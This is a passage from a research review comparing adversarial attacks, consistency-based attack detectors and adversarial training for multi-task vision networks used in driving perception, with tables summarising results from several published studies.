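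The attack in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) also disturbs a transformer's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each image patch draws on the others. It makes the network attend to patches it would normally ignore and moves the final features away from their original values. The table shows results for further tasks from both studies. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

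| Task | Measure | Clean | Encoder attacked | Dedicated attack | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | mIoU | 42.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Silva and colleagues |
| Depth (NYUv2) | Root mean square error | 0.49 | 1.46 | 2.60 | Silva and colleagues |
| Captioning (BLIP-2) | CIDEr | 129.1 | 7.2 | – | Silva and colleagues |
| Captioning (PaliGemma) | CIDEr | 131.4 | 16.4 | – | Pulfer and colleagues |
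| Open questions about images | Accuracy | 76.9 | 41.6 | – | Pulfer and colleagues |
| Finding images of a building | mAP | 67.3 | 1.1 | – | Pulfer and colleagues |

Depth is the clearest exception, since the encoder attack raised its error by less than half as much as an attack on the depth output did. Silva and colleagues found that attacks on attention harmed depth, segmentation and captioning more than attacks on the final features did, while the reverse held for classification and retrieval. They suggest that the first three tasks depend more on the spatial relations between parts of the image. An attacker can combine both methods to damage every task, though in the depth tests the combination was slightly weaker than attacking attention alone.

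These perturbations don't transfer well to other encoders. Silva and colleagues made them for a transformer version of CLIP, a public encoder for images and text. When tested on a convolutional version, the perturbations caused only 6% of image-to-text searches to fail to rank the right caption first. Transfer was much stronger with the ResNets on BDD100K, so it probably depends on how similar the encoders are in design and training.

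Fine-tuning the encoder can also block a perturbation made for the public version. Pulfer and colleagues tested this on classification with DINOv2. The feature attack reduced accuracy to 0.2% with the original encoder and to 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, accuracy under the same attack was 92.4%. This protection lasts only while the new weights stay private, because an attacker who obtains them can compute a new perturbation directly.

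## Can an attack on one task be detected from its disagreement with the others?

All outputs for one image describe the same scene, so they should agree. If an attacked network labels a parked car as road but its depth map still shows a car-shaped obstacle, one of the two outputs must be wrong. Two groups have built detectors based on this idea. Both groups' detectors catch most strong attacks but miss more attacks when the perturbation budget is small, and there is little evidence that they withstand an attacker who knows about them.

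Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*, give the example of an object detector that finds a ball where a depth estimator finds a flat surface. They warn that a shared encoder doesn't automatically make outputs agree, because ordinary training doesn't enforce agreement. Their method enforces it. For example, surface normals predicted directly from an image should match those derived from predicted depth.

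The disagreement between such routes can be scored without correct labels. The score had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual error, and it distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an *AUC* of 0.95, so a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. However, unfamiliar images are not designed to pass the check, as an attacker's images might be.

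### Matching boxes with masks

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compare the boxes from an object detector with the masks from an instance segmentation network. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and overlap enough, for instance with an intersection over union above 50%. If there are M matches among N_det boxes and N_seg masks, the two match ratios are

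C_det = M/N_det and C_seg = M/N_seg

and the consistency score is their harmonic mean:

C = 2 C_det C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either ratio is low. The system flags an image as attacked if C falls below a threshold. The table shows four invented cases for one street image.

| | Boxes | Masks | Matches | C_det | C_seg | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
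| Attack adds many false boxes | 40 | 9 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Attack hides one pedestrian's box | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Attack hides the same pedestrian's box and mask | 9 | 7 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

A threshold of 0.5 would catch the false boxes but miss both attacks on the pedestrian. The score counts every object equally, so one missing pedestrian in a busy street hardly changes it. If an attack removed every object from both outputs, the formula would give 0/0, just as it does for an empty road.

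### Results for 30 pairs of networks

Chen and colleagues tested the attack detector on the BDD100K networks whose transfer results appear above. They paired each of the six object detectors with each of the five segmentation networks and ran the same PGD attacks at 16/255 on the resulting 30 pairs.

Every pair had an AUC above 85%, most were above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. The share of attacks a car would catch also depends on the detection threshold. A rough estimate assumes that clean and attacked scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the threshold wrongly flags 5% of clean images. Under those assumptions, an AUC of 85% corresponds to catching about 43% of attacks, 95% to about 75%, and 99.9% to nearly all.

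Attacks with smaller perturbation budgets were harder to detect but can still do serious harm. At 8/255, half the budget of the main test, PGD cut the ResNet-50 detector's mAP from 30.2 to 4.2.

Surprisingly, the best pairs combined networks of related design with ResNet encoders. Attacks transfer strongly between such networks, so both outputs go wrong, but they go wrong in different ways because the attacker computes the perturbation from one network's loss without coordinating its effect on the other. When Chen and colleagues attacked the ResNet-50 detector, it reported many more false riders and motorcycles than the ResNet-50 segmentation network did. The false objects also differed in label and size, so few of them matched.

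Chen and colleagues say that less similar pairs did worse because attacks transferred less between them and left their outputs more consistent. This explanation seems incomplete, since ruining one output and sparing the other should also cause disagreement. Less similar pairs also agreed less on clean images, which may have contributed by leaving an attack less agreement to destroy. One of the segmentation networks, Mask2Former, also predicted many extra objects on clean images.

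Similar encoders make an attack easier to notice, but they also let one perturbation ruin both outputs. With different encoders, one output is more likely to remain usable.

The researchers also drove a test car towards a printed stop sign altered to fool the object detector. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detector missed the sign, the segmentation network still found it, and the system raised an alert. This is encouraging for detecting attacks on a single object, although one missing object changes the score more when few others are in view. The car only logged the alert, so the test didn't show how a car should respond to one.

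### Comparing edges

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier detector for a network that predicts segmentation and depth, the pair in the driving example, from a shared ResNet-18 encoder. The detector compares the edges in the input image, the segmentation and the depth map. An edge is a difference in colour between neighbouring pixels in the image, a boundary between classes in the segmentation, and a jump in distance in the depth map. The outline of a parked car, for example, should appear in all three.

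The method measures the similarity of each pair of edge maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns instead of single pixels. If at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds, the system flags the image. Klingner and colleagues set the thresholds so that 5% of clean images would cause a false alarm. They also added a training loss that rewards matching edges. On KITTI, this raised the detection rate for FGSM attacks of strength 8 from 70% to 97%.

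The table shows the percentage of altered images that the method detected. The attacks target only segmentation, and their strength is the root mean square change per pixel value, in levels out of 255.

| Dataset | Perturbation | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | FGSM | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 |
| KITTI | PGD | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| KITTI | Gaussian noise | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 |
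| Cityscapes | FGSM | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | PGD | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes | Gaussian noise | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Klingner and colleagues conclude that the method reliably detects all perturbations of strength 8 or more, but on KITTI it missed 29% of PGD attacks at that strength. They acknowledge that PGD at strength 4 or below can do great damage undetected, and suggest training networks to be more robust to small perturbations. They also expect the method to work less well when a perturbation covers only part of the image.

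False alarms are also a practical problem. The system processes 20 frames per second, so a 5% false alarm rate means one false alarm per second on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

The Gaussian noise results suggest that the method may partly be detecting the perturbation itself, whether or not it has damaged an output. Random noise does much less harm than an attack of the same strength, yet the method flagged it at least as often as PGD in every column. Noise and attacks both create small differences between neighbouring pixels, which count as edges in the image, and two of the three comparisons use the image's edges.

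In another test, on Cityscapes, most of the detection also came from comparing one output with the image, which a single-task network can do too. Disagreement between the tasks added comparatively little. At strength 4, comparing only the depth map with the image detected 97% of FGSM attacks, comparing only the segmentation with the image detected 98%, and all three comparisons together detected 100%. At strength 2, the depth comparison detected 35%, the segmentation comparison 4%, and all three together 43%.

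### Attacks that spare the other tasks

Some attackers may want the other outputs to remain correct, so that the system seems to be working normally. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, a different group from the one that developed MTA, define such a selective attack, called SMTA². It raises the loss of the target task t as far as possible without letting any other task's loss rise above its clean value:

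maximise Lₜ(x + δ, yₜ) over δ, subject to Lᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) ≤ Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) for every i ≠ t, and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The SMTA² tests use networks with a shared encoder. The Cityscapes network predicts segmentation, part segmentation (the parts of objects) and disparity, the shift of each point between two camera views, which indicates its distance. The table gives the target task's result under SMTA² and under ordinary PGD, which doesn't constrain the other tasks, both at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Depth and disparity errors are in the paper's units.

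| Dataset | Task attacked | Clean | Ordinary attack | SMTA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | Segmentation (mIoU) | 46.56 | 10.11 | 12.32 |
| NYUv2 | Depth (error) | 40.57 | 240.52 | 225.11 |
| NYUv2 | Surface normals (error) | 23.41 | 68.05 | 63.29 |
| Cityscapes | Segmentation (mIoU) | 54.20 | 11.31 | 10.02 |
| Cityscapes | Part segmentation (mIoU) | 51.82 | 14.65 | 12.22 |
| Cityscapes | Disparity (error) | 81.51 | 824.75 | 1008.44 |

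In all six cases, performance on both other tasks was at least as good as on clean images. On NYUv2, the ordinary attack on segmentation nearly doubled the depth error, from 40.57 to 78.36, while SMTA² left it at 39.56. An attacker can therefore stop the damage from spreading through a shared encoder while giving up little. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern under l2 budgets, and SMTA² also spared the other tasks in adversarially trained networks.

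Some preserved outputs improved. When SMTA² attacked depth on NYUv2, segmentation mIoU rose from 46.56 to 52.83, probably because SMTA² uses the correct labels for the preserved tasks, as the forgetting attack of Zhe and colleagues did. An attacker on the road wouldn't have these labels and would need a substitute, such as the network's own predictions for the clean image.

On Cityscapes, SMTA² did more damage than the ordinary attack, even though the ordinary attack could have used any perturbation available to SMTA². The ordinary attack must have failed to find some more harmful perturbations, unless it raised the loss further without worsening the reported measure as much.

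This affects Guo and colleagues' comparison with single-task networks at 4/255. Each figure below is the result on the attacked task, and they tested the single-task networks only against the ordinary attack.

| Task | Single-task network | Multi-task, ordinary attack | Multi-task, SMTA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 segmentation (mIoU) | 15.81 | 17.04 | 18.33 |
| NYUv2 depth (error) | 188.74 | 167.40 | 168.69 |
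| NYUv2 surface normals (error) | 58.17 | 53.88 | 53.87 |
| Cityscapes segmentation (mIoU) | 20.44 | 20.48 | 17.08 |
| Cityscapes part segmentation (mIoU) | 23.33 | 21.69 | 18.19 |
| Cityscapes disparity (error) | 499.70 | 490.15 | 644.12 |

The multi-task network did better than the single-task networks on all three NYUv2 tasks under both attacks. On Cityscapes, the two did about equally well under the ordinary attack, and the multi-task network did clearly worse only under SMTA². A better attack might have lowered the single-task results too, so the Cityscapes figures don't show that sharing made the network more vulnerable.

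A consistency check should detect a selective attack more easily than other kinds, because the preserved outputs are correct and contradict the false one. Guo and colleagues didn't test this. They call the attack stealthy because it preserves performance on the other tasks.

Disagreement between outputs can reveal an attack only if the outputs describe some of the same things. If an attacker makes the segmentation label the whole road as pavement, the depth map doesn't contradict it, because a flat surface fits either label. The edge method would detect only that the boundary between road and pavement is missing from the segmentation, because it compares edge positions and ignores class names. A second output that also assigns classes, such as object detection, would be a better check on labels.

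### An attacker who knows about the detector

An attack on both tasks could avoid the contradiction by making both outputs wrong in the same way. Both groups tested their detectors against this kind of attack.

Chen and colleagues first ran a joint attack on the sum of the two losses. They then added a term that rewards similar object proposals from the two networks. Judging by the clean scores, these networks were a transformer-based object detector and a ResNet-50 segmentation network, so they were not one of the closely related pairs with the highest AUC.

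| Attack | Detection mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Object detection only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Joint, rewarding consistency | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Even the plain joint attack gave a consistency score more than three times as high as an attack on one task. The adaptive version brought the score about halfway back to its clean value and still removed 96% of the detection mAP and 86% of the segmentation mAP. When the attack put the greatest reported emphasis on consistency, the AUC was still 0.95. On the rough assumptions above, a detector with that AUC would miss about a quarter of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues note that the loss used in this attack could be improved, so a better attacker might do better.

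Klingner and colleagues added a similar term that rewards matching edges, but it barely changed the detection rate. On Cityscapes at strength 4, the method detected 84% of joint PGD attacks without the term and 83% with it. They conclude that even an attacker with full knowledge can't fool the method, because damaging the outputs conflicts with keeping the edges consistent.

The conflict may be real, but the same result could occur if the two task losses have much larger gradients than the consistency term. They tried only two weights for the consistency term, 0.01 and 1. Attacking that term alone would show whether it can change the detection rate at all. They also tried Orthogonal PGD, which had fooled several detectors for classifiers. At strength 8 on KITTI, it lowered the detection rate from 71% to 62%, but at strength 4 on Cityscapes, the rate was slightly higher than under ordinary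 PGD.

There is a general reason to doubt very strong results for detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that a classifier that can reject images and is robust within a distance ε can be converted into one that never rejects and is robust within ε/2. Suppose the original classifier labels a clean image x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. If it rejects an image within ε/2 of x, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of that image for one the original accepts, and uses its label. The search always succeeds because x is in range, and the label is correct because any image found is at most ε from x.

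The search is far too slow for practical use, but the proof can be used to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

The theorem is about classifiers, but the argument needs only a rule for which outputs are acceptable, so it should extend to other tasks. If a pair of networks caught every harmful perturbation within 16/255, there would have to be an object detector that withstands every perturbation within 8/255. The experiments on BDD100K support only the claim that the check catches PGD attacks of the kinds tested. Such a check is still useful against attackers who don't know about it, and it makes the attack harder for those who do. But its detection rate doesn't measure how often the best possible attack would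 get through.

### Separate networks and a shared encoder

Chen and colleagues used a separate network for each task, so their results may not hold for a multi-task network. Sharing an encoder could make the tasks' errors more alike or easier for an attacker to coordinate. The separate ResNets show that similar features don't guarantee similar errors, but those networks learned their weights independently.

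The edge method worked with a shared encoder, though mostly by comparing outputs with the image. That comparison could also help against a coordinated attack. If an attacker made the segmentation and the depth map show the same false street, the two would agree, but neither would match the edges in the image. The method would flag the attack because two of its three comparisons would show a mismatch. The other check would give a high score to boxes and masks that described the same false street, so the attack would pass.

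A direct test would be to train the same two decoders on a shared encoder and on separate encoders, then run the same adaptive attack against both setups.

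## Does adversarial training change the comparison?

Adversarial training makes multi-task networks much harder to fool, but there is little evidence on whether it helps them more than it helps single-task networks. Mao and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks of both kinds on Cityscapes. The multi-task networks scored up to 2.40 points of mIoU higher, but they also had about twice as much training.

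### Two choices of loss

In adversarial training for one task, the attack and the training use the same loss. With several tasks, an engineer has to choose two sets of weights:

δ* = the permitted δ that maximises Σ aᵢLᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ)

training then lowers Σ wᵢLᵢ(x + δ*, yᵢ)

The attack weights aᵢ determine which attacked images the network trains on, and the task weights wᵢ determine what it learns from them. A driving network could train on images that attack only its segmentation, while learning to predict both segmentation and depth correctly. It could also train on attacks on the summed loss (Total), or on DGBA attacks, which set aᵢ to 1/Lᵢ.

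If the two sets of weights are the same, this is the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, with the total loss in place of a classifier's loss. If they differ, the network trains against perturbations that aren't the worst for its training loss.

Engineers may want to protect one main task or all of a network's tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly added auxiliary tasks to protect one main task, and left open whether adversarial training can protect all of them.

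### Street images

Mao and colleagues trained DRN-22 networks on Cityscapes for 200 epochs. For each small batch of images, the single-task procedure attacks the main task and updates the network once. The multi-task procedure updates the network twice, first after attacking the main task alone and then after attacking the weighted sum of all the losses, in which the auxiliary tasks have a weight of 0.01.

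The table shows the results at a budget of 4/255. "The other task" means segmentation or depth, whichever is not the main task.

| | Main task only | With the other task | With reconstruction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mIoU, clean | 41.95 | 43.27 | 43.65 | 43.26 |
| Segmentation mIoU, Houdini | 17.05 | 19.45 | 17.36 | 19.16 |
| Depth error, clean | 2.24 | 2.07 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
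| Depth error, PGD | 2.85 | 2.61 | 2.75 | 2.67 |

With adversarial training, adding the depth task raised segmentation mIoU under attack by 2.40 points, and adding the segmentation task lowered depth error by 8.4%. Adversarial training itself made a much larger difference than adding a task. Under the Houdini attack, the normally trained segmentation network had an mIoU of 5.04, and adversarial training alone raised it by 12 points. It also reduced the depth-only network's error under 100 steps of PGD from 10.80 to 2.85.

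Adding the depth task improved clean performance only relative to the adversarially trained segmentation-only network. Adversarial training had lowered that network's clean mIoU from 48.58 to 41.95, and adding depth recovered about a fifth of the loss.

Most of the depth gain also appears on clean images, where adding segmentation already lowered the error by 7.6%. The attack raised depth error above its clean level by nearly the same proportion in both networks, 27% without segmentation and 26% with it. The segmentation gain, however, goes beyond the difference on clean images. Under Houdini, the network with depth kept 45% of its clean mIoU, compared with 41% for the segmentation-only network. With normal training, adding depth had gained only 0.10 points against the same attack.

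### More varied images, or more training?

Mao and colleagues note that their multi-task procedure produces more varied attacked images because its two attacks use different losses. This variety could improve robustness even if learning about depth had no effect.

The extra variety was probably small, though. With a weight of 0.01, the depth gradient can reverse the change to a pixel value only where it has the opposite sign to the segmentation gradient and is more than 100 times as large. In the four-pixel example, both attacks would take the same step.

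The difference in training is larger. The multi-task network gets two attacks and two updates per batch, so over the same 200 epochs it trains on twice as many attacked images as the baseline and gets twice as many updates.

The network with reconstruction also received the extra updates and the second attack, but it gained only 0.31 points against Houdini, so neither can be enough to produce a gain of 2.40. On clean images, all three multi-task segmentation networks gained between 1.3 and 1.7 points. This suggests that longer training improved clean performance and that depth in particular improved robustness. But the paper gives one result per network, and chance could also produce a difference of two points.

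The attacks on depth seem to have run long enough. On the adversarially trained networks, the depth error was the same after 50 and 100 steps of PGD, and under MIM, whereas on the normally trained networks it was still rising. Mao and colleagues didn't test the networks with APGD.

### Auxiliary tasks for robust classifiers

Researchers have also added auxiliary tasks to the adversarial training of classifiers. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotated the training images and had the classifier predict the angle as well as the class. This task needs no extra labelling because the researchers choose the angle. They reported that the classifier was more robust than with adversarial training alone.

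Guided Adversarial Training (GAT), a later method by Ghamizi and colleagues, extends the idea. They designed it to provide the benefits of more training data without collecting more. GAT turns a single-task network into a multi-task one during adversarial training by adding either self-supervised tasks or tasks with additional labels from experts. It also penalises the curvature of the loss across tasks, which discourages gradients that change sharply between nearby images.

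GAT is designed to find a *Pareto-optimal* balance between the tasks. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) defines this as a point where no objective can improve without making another worse. For example, suppose one network has a main loss of 2 and an auxiliary loss of 3, and another has losses of 2 and 4. The second isn't Pareto-optimal, because the first has the same main loss and a lower auxiliary loss. A network with losses of 1 and 5 could be Pareto-optimal despite its high auxiliary loss, because its main loss is the lowest of the three. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't determine how much the main task should matter.

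A standard way to balance tasks during training is to choose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimise

‖Σ wᵢhᵢ‖²

where hᵢ is the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the shared parameters. A small step against the combined gradient lowers every loss, unless the combined gradient is zero. Suppose two tasks have uncorrelated gradients with norms of 10 and 1. The weights are then about 0.01 and 0.99, and both losses fall at the same rate. With equal weights, the first loss would fall 100 times as fast as the second.

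Ghamizi and colleagues report that GAT raised the AUC under attack from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 83% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, they report that it outperformed eight other adversarial training methods and reached a robust accuracy of 56.21% with a ResNet-50. This accuracy is slightly above the average for the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, though these networks differ in size and training data.

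These are large gains, especially on X-rays, but the curvature penalty may account for part of them. Comparing GAT with other complete methods doesn't separate the penalty's effect from the auxiliary task's. Both results are for classification, so they are weak evidence about a network that outputs a segmentation and a depth map.

### Protecting all tasks at once

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarial training can protect every task. They trained five versions of the NYUv2 network whose three tasks share the whole encoder, each on images from a different attack. Three of the attacks each targeted one task, and the other two were Total and DGBA.

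Zhang and colleagues adapted Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT), which is based on PGD. FAT normally avoids very strong training images by stopping an attack soon after it fools a classifier. One setting limits the total number of steps, and another sets how many steps to continue after the attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues set both to 20, so the early stop should have had no effect.

The table gives the ARP for PGD attacks at 8/255. Lower values mean less damage.

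| Training images | Segmentation attacked | Normals attacked | Depth attacked | Total attack | DGBA attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 46.65 | 53.36 | 105.74 | 58.79 | 88.51 |
| Segmentation attacks | 14.67 | 6.60 | 16.70 | 19.41 | 19.92 |
| Normals attacks | 20.20 | 10.61 | 25.52 | 25.78 | 29.26 |
| Depth attacks | 16.60 | 8.41 | 14.12 | 18.48 | 20.31 |
| Total attacks | 13.21 | 6.26 | 13.16 | 16.03 | 16.62 |
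| DGBA attacks | 13.58 | 5.97 | 12.76 | 15.98 | 16.64 |

Adversarial training reduced the ARP from a range of 46.65–105.74 to a range of 5.97–29.26. DGBA is a much stronger attack than Total on an ordinary network, but training on DGBA images and training on Total images worked almost equally well, with average ARPs of 13.0 and 13.1 over the five attacks.

Protection also spread between tasks. Training only on segmentation attacks cut the ARP of a depth attack from 105.74 to 16.70. Training on depth attacks lowered it only slightly more, to 14.12. A shared encoder lets an attack on one task damage the others, and it seems to let training against one attack protect against attacks on other tasks too.

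Attacks on normals made the least useful training images, even for defending against attacks on normals. The paper doesn't explain this.

DGBA was the strongest attack on all five trained networks, but its lead over Total fell from 30 points on the ordinary network to less than 1 point on the networks trained with Total or DGBA images. The depth-only attack no longer had the highest ARP, presumably because it could no longer cause extremely large depth errors.

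### The cost on clean images

ARP compares each network with its own clean performance, so it doesn't measure how much adversarial training lowers that performance. According to Zhang and colleagues, PGD training lowered clean performance by 13.75% to 16.53% on average. Nearly all of this drop came from segmentation and depth.

| Training images | Clean segmentation mIoU | Clean depth error | Clean mean error of normals |
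|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 25.88 | 0.55 | 17.28° |
| Total attacks | 14.99 | 0.66 | 17.72° |
| DGBA attacks | 15.67 | 0.67 | 17.54° |

The network trained on DGBA images lost 39% of its clean mIoU, a serious drawback for a system that needs accurate segmentation. Its performance under DGBA is roughly a third worse on average than the ordinary network's clean performance, counting both the clean losses and the damage from the attack. The ordinary network gets 89% worse under the same attack.

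Training with single-step FGSM attacks lowered performance by only 3.58% to 5.54%. Of the networks trained this way, the one trained on segmentation attacks alone had the lowest ARP against all five attacks. Under a DGBA attack, for example, its ARP was 8.83, compared with 9.65 for the network trained on Total images and 11.91 for the one trained on DGBA images. This is further evidence that balancing the attack doesn't necessarily produce better training images. But Zhang and colleagues tested these networks only with FGSM, and a network that withstands single-step attacks can still fail against PGD.

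None of these tables includes adversarially trained single-task networks. The results show that adversarial training protects a fully shared network, but not whether three separate networks would be more robust with the same training. Without adversarial training, the separate networks had an ARP of 73.41 under the strongest PGD attack in the paper's main comparison, and the fully shared network had 105.74. Adversarial training reduced the shared network's ARP to about 17, a larger change than the gap between the shared and separate networks.

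### Selective attacks on defended networks

Guo and colleagues tested SMTA², their attack that damages one task and spares the others, on multi-task networks trained against PGD. The table gives the result on the attacked task at 4/255, with SMTA² using automatically chosen task weights.

| Attacked task | SMTA², ordinary network | SMTA², defended network | Ordinary PGD, defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
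| NYUv2 segmentation (mIoU) | 18.33 | 30.99 | 27.37 |
| NYUv2 depth (error) | 168.69 | 61.50 | 63.36 |
| NYUv2 surface normals (error) | 53.87 | 30.73 | 32.59 |
| Cityscapes segmentation (mIoU) | 17.08 | 31.22 | 30.98 |
| Cityscapes part segmentation (mIoU) | 18.19 | 31.16 | 34.78 |
| Cityscapes disparity (error) | 644.12 | 114.18 | 112.85 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage, but the attack remained selective. At 8/255, SMTA² raised the depth error on NYUv2 to 73.72 on the defended network, compared with 225.11 on the ordinary one. The other two tasks again did at least as well as they do on the ordinary network with clean images.

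It is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the attack, because the paper repeats the ordinary networks' clean scores for the defended ones, and adversarial training usually lowers clean performance. Under ordinary PGD at 4/255, the defended network's NYUv2 depth error was between 59 and 63 whichever task the attack targeted. Its error may therefore have been well above the listed clean value of 40.57 before any attack.

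If so, SMTA² was harder to carry out than on the ordinary networks, because keeping the other tasks at the listed scores meant raising their performance above what the defended network achieved by itself. It could do this because it used the correct labels. An attack that only left the other outputs unchanged might do more damage to the target task.

The attack also seems to have missed some stronger perturbations. With manually chosen weights, Cityscapes segmentation scored slightly better under a budget of 8/255 (32.56) than under 4/255 (30.29). The larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so a thorough attack would do at least as much damage to the same network. This study has no adversarially trained single-task networks either.

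### What a controlled test needs

A fair test has to separate the effect of learning a second task from the effects of extra training and more varied attacked images. It could do this by comparing four versions of the driving network's segmentation, each trained with two attacks and two updates per batch.

| Network | Attacks on each batch | Losses that train the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| A | Segmentation, from two random starting points | Segmentation |
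| B | Segmentation, then segmentation and depth | Segmentation |
| C | Segmentation, from two random starting points | Segmentation and depth |
| D | Segmentation, then segmentation and depth | Segmentation and depth |

Network B needs a depth decoder to compute the second attack. Researchers can train this decoder without letting its loss change the encoder, so that B trains on the more varied images but its encoder learns nothing from the depth labels. Variety helps if B beats A, and learning depth helps by itself if C beats A. Comparing only D with A, even with equal training, would mix the two effects. The joint attack should also give depth enough weight to change the perturbation, which a weight of 0.01 probably doesn't.

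Using the same number of updates doesn't quite equalize compute, because an extra decoder adds work to every step. Going by the NYUD-v2 measurements of Vandenhende and colleagues, A could run nearly 40% more attack steps or updates for the same compute as D. Researchers could train A twice, once with the same number of steps as D and once with the same compute.

The researchers should then run the same attacks on segmentation against all four networks, including APGD at several budgets. PGD alone isn't enough, since Ghamizi and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of tuned task weights largely disappeared under APGD and WGD. To check for gradient masking, the researchers should also test the perturbations made for each network on the other three.

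Training each version three times would require 12 networks, plus three more for the equal-compute version of A. To answer the question for all tasks, researchers would also need to adversarially train networks for depth alone and compare the two single-task networks with the multi-task one under several joint attacks. That comparison reverses the compute advantage, because two separate networks need more computation than one shared network.
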